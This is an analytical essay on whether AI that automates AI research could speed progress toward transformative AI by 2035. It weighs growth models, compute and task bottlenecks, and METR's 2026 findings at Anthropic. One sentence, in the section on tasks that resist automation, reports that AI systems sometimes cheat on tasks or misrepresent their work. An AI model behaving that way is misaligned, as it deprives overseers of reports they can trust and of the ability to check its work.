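In the first column, software would become infinitely good after 7.7 months. This is hyperbolic growth, which no real system can sustain. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before that point and bend the curve into an S-shape. Nobody knows at what point this slowdown would begin for AI research.

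The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but λ affects how sharply. Setting β to 1 makes λ 1.2 in the first column, which is probably too high, since it implies that researchers get more productive as their numbers grow. If λ is 0.5 and *r* is still 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take 7.8 months. When *r* is 0.7, a λ of 0.5 also makes the slowdown gentler, and ten doublings take 21 months instead of 30.

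### Estimates of the returns to research

Ideas get harder to find in most fields. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and Cunningham and colleagues cite their work as evidence that steady progress takes ever more research effort. The same pattern holds for the economy as a whole, where growth stayed roughly constant over the 20th century while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

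This evidence shows that β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Chip research, for example, has become much harder, yet Davidson estimated that the cost of computing has historically halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, the estimate was about five halvings. These estimates give *r* values of about 7 and 5, though Forethought warns that they may be somewhat too high. For the economy as a whole, *r* is below 1 because income per person has grown more slowly than research effort.

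Much of the later work on AI software draws on estimates by Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho of Epoch AI. They compared how quickly the training efficiency of image-recognition models improved between 2012 and 2022 with how quickly the research field grew. Efficiency doubled about every nine months. To measure research effort, they counted the authors in a publications database who had written papers involving both computer vision and deep learning. According to Forethought, their median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, and a preliminary analysis of language models gave a value at least as high. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe Epoch's evidence across different fields as imperfect and mixed.

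Counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort because it leaves out people who don't publish and gives the same weight to a student's first paper as to an expert's full-time work. If the average researcher got better over the decade, effort grew faster than the number of authors, and the true *r* is lower.

The estimate also measures the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of copies a company can run depends on the compute needed to run one. This is probably a smaller problem, because OpenAI found that the two kinds of efficiency improved at nearly the same rate in image recognition, with training efficiency doubling every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. A more serious weakness is that researchers had more and more compute for experiments throughout the period, so the extra chips may have made possible some of the progress attributed to the researchers.

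Eth and Davidson start from this evidence and add a rougher comparison from across computer science. The median type of algorithm became about 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while the number of American programming jobs grew about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 4, which they advise treating with particular caution.

Eth and Davidson then adjust *r* for what these data leave out. Better prompting, fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, which might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture, might double it again. After these adjustments they put *r* at about 1 to 4, then lower it to about 0.5 to 2 because an explosion with fixed chips would have no growing supply of compute for experiments. These adjustments are judgements,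 and the last one moves much of the range below 1, so the data alone don't settle whether a software loop would accelerate.

A newer estimate by Cunningham and colleagues puts *r* almost exactly at the boundary of 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs, including both staff and experimental compute, have each tripled every year. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would raise *r* to about 2.1. But inputs may also be growing faster, which would lower *r*. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

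Cunningham and colleagues also drop the assumption that research labour rises in step with software. Their model multiplies *r* by how strongly research effort responds to better AI and by how strongly AI capabilities respond to better algorithms. The loop could therefore fail to sustain itself with *r* above 1 if new models were much better at exams but only slightly better at research, and it could sustain itself with *r* below 1 if a small gain in ability made each copy far more useful. Their rough calculation suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

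### How many years an explosion could compress

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much AI that does AI research could speed up progress. Their simulation begins when a company fully automates its AI research, which they define as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on. A "year of progress" means the recent yearly improvement from compute and software together, or about a tenfold rise in effective compute. They attribute half of this to software, so three years of progress from software alone equals six years of software progress at the recent rate.

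The result depends mainly on three quantities. One is how much faster software improves immediately after automation. Davidson and Houlden estimate 2 to 32 times the 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8, based on surveys of AI researchers, a list of things automated researchers could do and a simple growth model. Another is *r*, which they estimate at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting the historical estimates for limited experiment compute and for AI systems that become smarter as well as more numerous.

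The third is how far software can improve before it reaches a fundamental limit. If the first fully automated researchers take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to train, about four orders of magnitude of improvement would make training as efficient as human learning. Davidson and Houlden expect better data and learning algorithms to allow more than that, and estimate 6 to 16 orders of magnitude in total, though they say this involves a lot of guesswork.

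They drew many combinations of values from these ranges and simulated each one.

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three separated GPT-3.5 from o3.

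Making three years' worth of progress in one year doesn't require much further acceleration. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed that fast for a year, it would deliver four years' worth. Ten years' worth would be much harder, because progress would have to keep accelerating and the limit would have to be more than ten orders of magnitude away.

In many of the simulations, the acceleration is brief. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling of software, reaching zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the limit is ten orders of magnitude (about 33 doublings) away, *r* falls to 1 after only five or six doublings. Progress then starts to slow, though from a very high speed. The initial jump therefore matters at least as much as whether *r* starts slightly above or below 1.

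The probabilities deserve little weight. Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump, but this follows almost entirely from the two ends of their range for *r*. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6, which puts 58% of it above 1. A range of 0.3 to 3 would fit the evidence about as well and put 48% above 1.

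Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trust only its broad conclusion. They think progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as today, and possibly more than ten times, but not thirty times without a new paradigm. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect less. They doubt that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, which is about one year's worth.

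Even the moderate outcome would matter for whether TAI arrives by 2035. Compressing three years of progress into one brings TAI two years closer, and compressing ten years into one brings it nine years closer. But all these probabilities are conditional on a company fully automating its research, and they don't indicate when that will happen.

### Chip design and chip production

Software is the fastest feedback loop because a company can install new software on chips it already has. AI could also help design better chips, and eventually help build more of them. Either would provide more computing power to run more automated researchers.

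AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and test programs, has already contributed a little to software and chip design. According to Whitfill and Wu, it found algorithms that cut the time to train a language model by 1%. Genewein and colleagues report that it also found improvements to chip circuits that went into production.

The chip-design loop might accelerate even if the software loop did not. The *r* for software is the number of doublings in software produced by doubling research effort, and the *r* for chips is the equivalent number for chip performance. Both kinds of improvement increase the number of automated researchers, so in a simple model progress accelerates if the two values add up to more than 1. With historical values of 5 to 7 for chips, the total would be far above 1 whatever the value for software. However, the spending behind those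 values also paid for laboratories and equipment. Automated researchers would produce fewer doublings for the same increase in effort if they had to wait for physical tests.

They would also have to wait months for factories to make a new chip, and the improved chips would start out as a small part of the world's stock. If the stock grows 1.5-fold in a year, a third of it is new at the end. Even if every chip made that year were twice as powerful as it would otherwise have been, total computing power would be only a third higher.

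Chip production is slower still, because the factories, the machines inside them and the power stations it requires take years to build. At present this loop works mainly by AI companies spending revenue and investment on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that it could in principle sustain an acceleration without any improvement in algorithms, if better AI raised output enough to pay for the compute that makes AI better again. Robots might eventually shorten construction times. But if a company automates its research in 2030 and this leads to new chip factories, they may affect only the last few years before 2035.

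### When the software loop fades

If *r* is below 1, the software loop slows down from the start, but it can still produce a large one-time gain. With *r* at 0.7, β at 1 and a first doubling that takes a month, software improves about 84-fold in the first year, compared with about fourfold at today's pace, by Forethought's estimate. It improves a further sixfold in the second year and about threefold in the third, by which time progress is slower than it is today. After five years, software has improved about 8,000-fold. That is 3.9 years' worth of overall AI progress, all from software, compared with 2.4 years' worth if software had tripled every year.

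In practice, the stock of chips would probably keep growing, which would allow more AI researchers to run. With *r* below 1, the software loop cannot sustain itself, but it amplifies the effect of this growth. In the long run, each doubling of the chip stock brings *r*/(1 − *r*) doublings of software, or about 2.3 doublings at *r* = 0.7 and one at *r* = 0.5.

On the slower path for compute, effective compute grows tenfold a year until the end of 2030. Without automated research, this path brings 7.3 years' worth of progress at today's pace by the end of 2035. If a company automates its research at the end of 2030, with *r* at 0.7, the total rises to 9.9 years' worth if the first doubling takes one month, or 8.9 if it takes two. These figures assume that the researchers get enough compute for their experiments, and a shortage would lower them.

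If TAI is eight or nine years away at today's pace, it would therefore arrive after 2035 with scaling alone, but by 2035 with this weak form of recursive improvement. If it is fifteen years away, a loop that fades would not be enough to bring it by 2035.

The start date matters less than it would for a constant speed-up, because so much of the gain comes in the first year. Automation would still give a total of 9.7 if it started at the end of 2032, and 8.9 if it started at the end of 2034.

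## What could slow or stop that feedback?

The totals above assume that automated researchers get all the compute they need for experiments. But a company could run short of compute, time, data, or people for the tasks AI cannot do. Any of these shortages would make extra AI researchers less useful, and a severe one could make them nearly useless.

### Compute for experiments

Testing a new training method usually requires training models with and without it. Automating research increases the number of researchers but not the number of chips, and the AI researchers also need chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, including training that did not directly feed into a released model.

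How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma):

*F* = [*γK*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *γ*)*L*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*F* is research effort, *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. A high σ means labour can easily replace compute.

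If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes *F* = 1/(0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*). When *K* and *L* are both 1, effort is also 1. With compute fixed, ten times the labour raises effort to 1.82. As labour grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and effort approaches 2, so adding labour can never more than double it. The table shows how the result changes with σ when compute stays fixed.

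| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | unlimited | unlimited |

When σ is below 1, there is always a ceiling on what a company can achieve, though at σ = 0.8 it is high enough that the company might not get near it for years. The ceiling also rises in proportion to compute, so tripling the chips used for experiments triples the ceiling.

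Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to staff, and companies respond by increasing their compute per employee by more than 1%, then σ is above 1. This method gave an estimate of 2.58, which would make labour a very good substitute for compute.

Their second approach assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. It therefore counts how many such experiments a company can afford, which gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

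Both answers come from the same trend, which is that wages fell as a share of companies' research spending over the decade. In the first approach, compute got cheaper relative to staff, so companies seem to have replaced people with compute. In the second, near-frontier experiments got more expensive relative to staff because training runs grew. If companies still spent a rising share on these experiments, they presumably couldn't do without them.

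The choice of approach therefore determines whether a software explosion is possible in the model. If σ is above 1, an explosion depends only on whether research labour grows fast enough to outpace diminishing returns. If σ is below 1, each improvement would also have to make the next one easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is strong. The study has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the wages are partly guesses from job postings. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second approach, this implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the estimate comes entirely from changes in headcount. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they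 calculated compute prices differently, though the margin of error for that figure includes 1.

A better guide might be whether small experiments predict what works at large scale. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Scaling laws let researchers extrapolate from very small models, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The history of scaling laws supports both sides. Kaplan and colleagues drew the wrong lesson about model size from small models, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it with experiments on models still far smaller than the largest of the time.

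The best reply to the compute objection is that automated researchers might get better at this kind of extrapolation. If they learn to get the same information from an experiment a tenth of the size, they can run ten times as many on the same chips. A one-time gain would only raise the limit set by compute, so they would have to keep improving to sustain an acceleration.

Companies could measure much of this themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising how much labour and compute teams receive. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

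### Tasks that resist automation

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out that when you speed up part of a program, the time the rest takes limits the overall gain. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours, and AI can do 90 of those hours' work 30 times as fast. The project now takes 13 hours, 3 for the AI and 10 for the person, so it goes 7.7 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would only raise this to 10 times.

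*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the objection to AI 2027, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years.

Amdahl's calculation assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows some substitution between tasks. If people have to do 10% of the tasks, they can all move to those, so each task gets ten times as much human effort. More of everything else can also partly make up for what remains scarce. For instance, someone who can run a thousand experiments can choose them less carefully. The ceiling on research output is then the human share of tasks raised to the power −1/(1 − σ), where σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, from a model of AI and the economy.

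| Tasks only people can do | Speed-up if AI is 30 times as fast at the rest (Amdahl) | Ceiling with unlimited AI (Amdahl) | Ceiling with unlimited AI (σ = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 | 6 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 5 | 62 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 10 | about 370 |
| 1% | 23 | 100 | about 130,000 |

Amdahl's ceiling is the case in which σ is zero. The ceilings in the last column are much higher, but a company would need an enormous AI workforce to approach them. With 10% of tasks left to people and AI labour worth 100 times the human staff, Tadepalli's formula gives 68 times the original output. The σ of 0.61 rests largely on how machines and workers substitute for each other across the whole economy, and no one has measured σ for research tasks. If σ were 0.2, the ceiling with a 10% human share would be about 18 times the original output.

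The human share of research work can also keep shrinking. In Tadepalli's model, AI never fully automates research, but an explosion can still happen if the human share falls fast enough. He estimates the rate from METR's time horizons and task lengths, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. That would be fast enough, so he thinks AI's inefficiency at research is a more likely obstacle than the tasks it cannot do.

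Both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He says this figure is not a probability. His model leaves out compute for experiments and ranks tasks only by how long they take a person. Deciding which of two ideas to pursue might take an experienced researcher ten minutes, so in the model that decision would have been automated long ago.

This ability to pick questions and experiments that turn out to matter is often called research taste. It also matters for the compute bottleneck, because choosing experiments better is one of the main ways labour could replace compute. AI's taste seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was testing its own model, and choosing a good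 next step is easier to test than choosing a direction for a year's work.

Checking results may be harder to hand over to AI. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. If a person has to spend one hour checking each result that would have taken them 20 hours to produce, research can go at most 20 times as fast, however good the AI is.

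AI will probably help most where checking results takes little compute. A program can easily measure whether a change makes a model run faster, but testing a new architecture takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half of the compute a model uses, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute use falls by only about half, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process.

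The last tasks may not need humans for long. A commenter on the Amdahl essay expects nearly every task to be fully automated at around the same time, except those that need vision or physical work. If so, the human share could fall from 10% to almost nothing fairly quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, which found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But they add that there is little data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much these will slow research.

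### Work that takes time

Adding researchers cannot make a training run finish sooner. Chan and colleagues say the largest runs can take three months or more, and they know of no direct evidence on how much this would limit progress.

If every generation of AI needs a three-month training run, a company can train at most four generations a year. Progress could still speed up if each generation improved more on the last. Effective compute now grows tenfold a year, or 1.8-fold every three months, so progress at three times that pace would require a 5.6-fold improvement per generation. But the researchers designing each generation would be several months behind the newest ideas, and it is unclear how large a leap they could manage.

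Companies could also use shorter training runs. Shortening a run from 90 days to 30 on the same chips cuts its compute by two-thirds, which loses about half a year of progress at today's pace. Today, that loss would outweigh the 60 days saved. If progress were three times as fast, researchers could make up the loss in about 58 days, so the shorter run would start to be worthwhile. Long training runs would therefore slow a rapid acceleration, but probably wouldn't prevent progress from becoming two or three times as fast.

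Chan and colleagues mention that developers could also keep improving one model with further training and better tools instead of starting again, but they don't know how far this could go. Some of that training takes time too. If a model learns from projects that take it a week, each attempt lasts a week, even if many run at once.

### Data and physical experiments

AI research suits automation partly because much of it happens on computers and produces quick results. An AI agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the model improved. Feedback is slower in other fields. Chan and colleagues point to biology, where progress may depend on expensive and noisy physical experiments.

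A shortage of human data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. Training on problems whose answers a program can check needs less human data, but it is uncertain how widely this will work.

Researchers disagree about how much apparent algorithmic progress has come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of it has. Some of these gains, such as those from filtering bad text out of the training data, are available only once. AI might be able to produce others, such as those from building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an opposing view that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from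 the same data, in which case better algorithms would ease the data shortage.

The more serious possibility is that the loop works but mainly improves the abilities useful for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. In their model, the narrow ones can accelerate on their own. AI could then become very good at making algorithms more efficient while remaining mediocre at running a hospital or choosing a drug to develop. It might also never produce the major breakthroughs that would let models learn quickly in new environments.

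This would weaken the recursive route to TAI even if the loop never ran short of compute. A narrow system could still develop broad abilities, for instance by discovering an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples. The lack of real-world data would then matter much less, because a system could learn a new job from roughly as much experience as a person needs.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

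The philosopher David Thorstad combined several of these objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) to dispute the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this would require extraordinarily fast growth for a long time, and that defenders of the claim therefore need very good evidence.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect slower growth. Good ideas become harder to find, and a process with many essential parts can go only as fast as the part that is hardest to improve. Physical resources also run out. His most distinctive argument is that computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting has improved roughly in a straight line. Even if AI kept doubling its inputs, then, its intelligence might not keep doubling. He concludes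 that neither David Chalmers nor Nick Bostrom, philosophers who have defended the hypothesis, gives enough reason to expect the growth it requires.

Thorstad is right that the burden of proof is high for a claim this strong, but his arguments do not rule out accelerating progress. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find if research effort grows fast enough to compensate, as it does in many of Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

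The comparison with chess is hard to interpret because intelligence has no natural unit, so a linear trend in test scores can accompany almost any change in usefulness. The feedback loop depends on how much each gain in ability adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### Would AI research come first?

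In "From AGI to Superintelligence," part II of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that "we don't need to automate everything—just AI research." In his view, automated AI researchers would build superintelligence, which would then solve the remaining problems in robotics and other fields.

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy rather than from research and development, which they said accounts for only a modest part of economic growth. They also argued that much of a typical researcher's job involves tasks besides abstract reasoning, such as using equipment and working with colleagues, so AI that could do the whole job could also do most other jobs. They thought a shortage of compute for experiments would keep AI research from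 racing ahead on its own.

Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, give several reasons why AI research might be automated first. It is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and automating it would give a company a large advantage over its competitors. AI companies also have better data on their own work than on anyone else's.

These reasons make it likely that AI will do a large part of AI research early, but they are less convincing as reasons to think it will do the rest early. Even the commenter who expects automation to arrive everywhere at once thinks that an AI able to replace the best AI researchers would probably need to match the best human experts at almost everything except vision. This is close to Erdil and Barnett's view.

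If they are right, the feedback loop could be strong and still add little to the case for a short timeline. An AI that could completely replace AI researchers could already do much of the world's office work, so it might count as TAI or nearly so. Full automation of AI research would then arrive too late to bring TAI forward by much, although it could still determine what happened afterwards. The recursive route to TAI would therefore depend on partial automation, where unautomated tasks limit the gains most.

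### Is a weak loop enough?

Qureshi's *Pathways to short TAI timelines* accepts that bottlenecks and diminishing returns cast doubt on a long period of explosive growth, but argues that progress could still be fast enough without one. A sceptic therefore has to show that the feedback is too weak to produce TAI by 2035.

This is correct, and TAI could still arrive in 2034 even if Thorstad is right about everything. However, a bottleneck that prevents an explosion also limits how much a weaker loop can contribute, and we can calculate that limit from the growth model. If automation can never raise research effort to more than *M* times what it would otherwise have been, software can never be more than *M*<sup>*r*</sup> times as good as it would otherwise have been, where *r* is the returns to research.

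Effective compute now grows tenfold a year, so the feedback loop adds at most *r* × log<sub>10</sub>(*M*) years of progress at that pace.

| Most that automation can multiply research effort | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the ceiling at σ = 0.5) | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 16 (the ceiling at σ = 0.8) | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 100 | 1.4 years | 2 years | 4 years |

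On the slower path for compute, ordinary research brings 7.3 years' worth of progress by the end of 2035. If research effort can only double and *r* is 1, the loop affects whether TAI arrives by then only if TAI requires between 7.3 and 7.6 years' worth of progress. A sceptic who could establish a σ of 0.5 would therefore need to show very little else. Qureshi's point is much stronger if research effort can grow 16-fold or 100-fold, and the existing estimates of σ are not good enough to distinguish these cases.

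The kind of shortage also matters for Qureshi's "New Spark" scenario, in which compute scaling runs into a serious bottleneck but automated researchers keep progress going at its current rate. This could work if the bottleneck is data, because the researchers could look for methods that need less of it. It is much less plausible if the bottleneck is chips or electricity, because experiments would be short of them too. With *r* at 1, software can keep tripling every year only if research effort also triples every year. If the compute for experiments stopped growing and σ were 0.5, automated researchers could keep that up for less than eight months.

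## Has AI already begun to speed up AI research?

AI has probably begun to speed up AI research, at least at Anthropic. METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, spent eleven weeks at the company in 2026. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's staff also say that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, but that is a measure of their own output, not of how fast the models improve.

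### Why a large uplift can mean a small acceleration

AI can speed up a single task, such as writing the code for an experiment. Labour uplift is the gain across all of a researcher's work, including tasks where AI helps little. Acceleration of progress is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did before. It is usually much smaller than the task speedup or the labour uplift, and it matters most for the date of TAI.

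Suppose a researcher's 40-hour week consists of 24 hours of coding and 16 hours of reading results, talking to colleagues and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the same work takes 18.4 hours, a labour uplift of about 2.2. Research also needs compute for experiments, which AI assistance does not supply. If labour and compute carry equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, research effort is multiplied by the square root of the uplift, or about 1.47. Better software accounts for about half of AI progress, and the other half comes from more training compute, which grows no faster than before. Overall progress is therefore about 1.24 times as fast (0.5 × 1.47 + 0.5).

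On the same assumptions, an uplift of 12 would make progress 2.2 times as fast, so the staff's figure and METR's could both be right. If σ were 0.5, the same uplift would make progress only 1.4 times as fast, and even unlimited research labour could not raise that above 1.5.

### METR's trials with programmers

METR had good reason to distrust what people say about their own productivity. In its 2025 randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

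The tools in that trial are long out of date, so it is poor evidence of how AI affects researchers' work now. But it is still a strong reason to be cautious about self-reports, because the developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

In early 2026, METR (2026) published new data suggesting that AI was now speeding developers up. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. The experiment had also become hard to run, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI and some refused to take part. AI probably helps most with the missing tasks, so the estimates are probably too low.

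Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only task speed. METR needed an AI company's internal records to find out whether AI systems were improving faster.

### Twice the earlier rate

METR published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

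METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's simpler summary that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

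In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies. Under other assumptions about difficulty, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

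When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is Anthropic catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are misleading. The difference matters for TAI because a company catching up with its rivals does not bring the most advanced systems any closer.

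Another possible cause is a one-time jump. In spring 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new family of models above its Opus line. Moving to a larger kind of model brings a sudden gain, and a straight line drawn through that gain can look like faster progress. thezvi notes that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped at Mythos and its rate did not otherwise change. That is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included. Adding them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had given in a recent system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model).

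The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. They may not all be separate pieces of evidence. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models and may be different versions of the same systems. The differences in score are only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate of 29 points a year.

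dprkay redrew METR's graph to allow for both a jump and a change of slope. This also fitted well, with progress after the jump at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Researchers would need time to benefit from a better model, so dprkay also tried starting the new slope ten weeks later, and got 1.69.

| Data and method | Rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
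| Anthropic's models, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models, METR | 1.4 |
| Jump at Mythos, then a new slope, dprkay | 1.63 |
| Jump at Mythos, new slope ten weeks later, dprkay | 1.69 |

All of these ratios are above 1, so it would be surprising if nothing had changed. The size of the change is much less certain, and a few months of scores for a handful of models are too little data to determine it. dprkay thinks that METR is right about the present, but that the acceleration was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026.

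METR relied on more than AECI. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, where answers can be checked by a program or against a clear standard. According to Bot Mutiny, METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to real work and warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

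METR does not seem to have set out to find this result, since thezvi says its team did not expect a substantial acceleration. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Progress could have sped up for other reasons, such as more staff or larger training runs. METR is confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, did not happen. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

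If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. That would count against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments tightly limits what extra labour can achieve, since the speedup in the simple model above is at most 1.5 when σ is 0.5. But if progress is really only 1.3 times as fast, the same 80% share means AI alone speeds it up by a factor of only 1.24, which is possible even with a low σ.

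The 80% figure is one of the weakest in METR's assessment. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. Another Anthropic researcher gave METR a "favored interpretation" that had nothing to do with AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

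The interviews do offer a plausible account of how AI helps. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. People still decide what to test in this account. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

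The twelvefold figure comes from informal emoji polls of staff on the company's Slack. In October, users of the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive at their own work as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its 2025 trial is a good reason for that caution.

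Even an accurate answer could overstate the benefit to Anthropic. Someone who runs twelve times as many experiments presumably started with the most promising ones, so the extra experiments are worth less. People may also count work they wouldn't have bothered to do without AI. A researcher who makes ten polished charts instead of one may feel ten times as productive, even if the other nine didn't affect any decisions.

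### Whether the speed-up could continue

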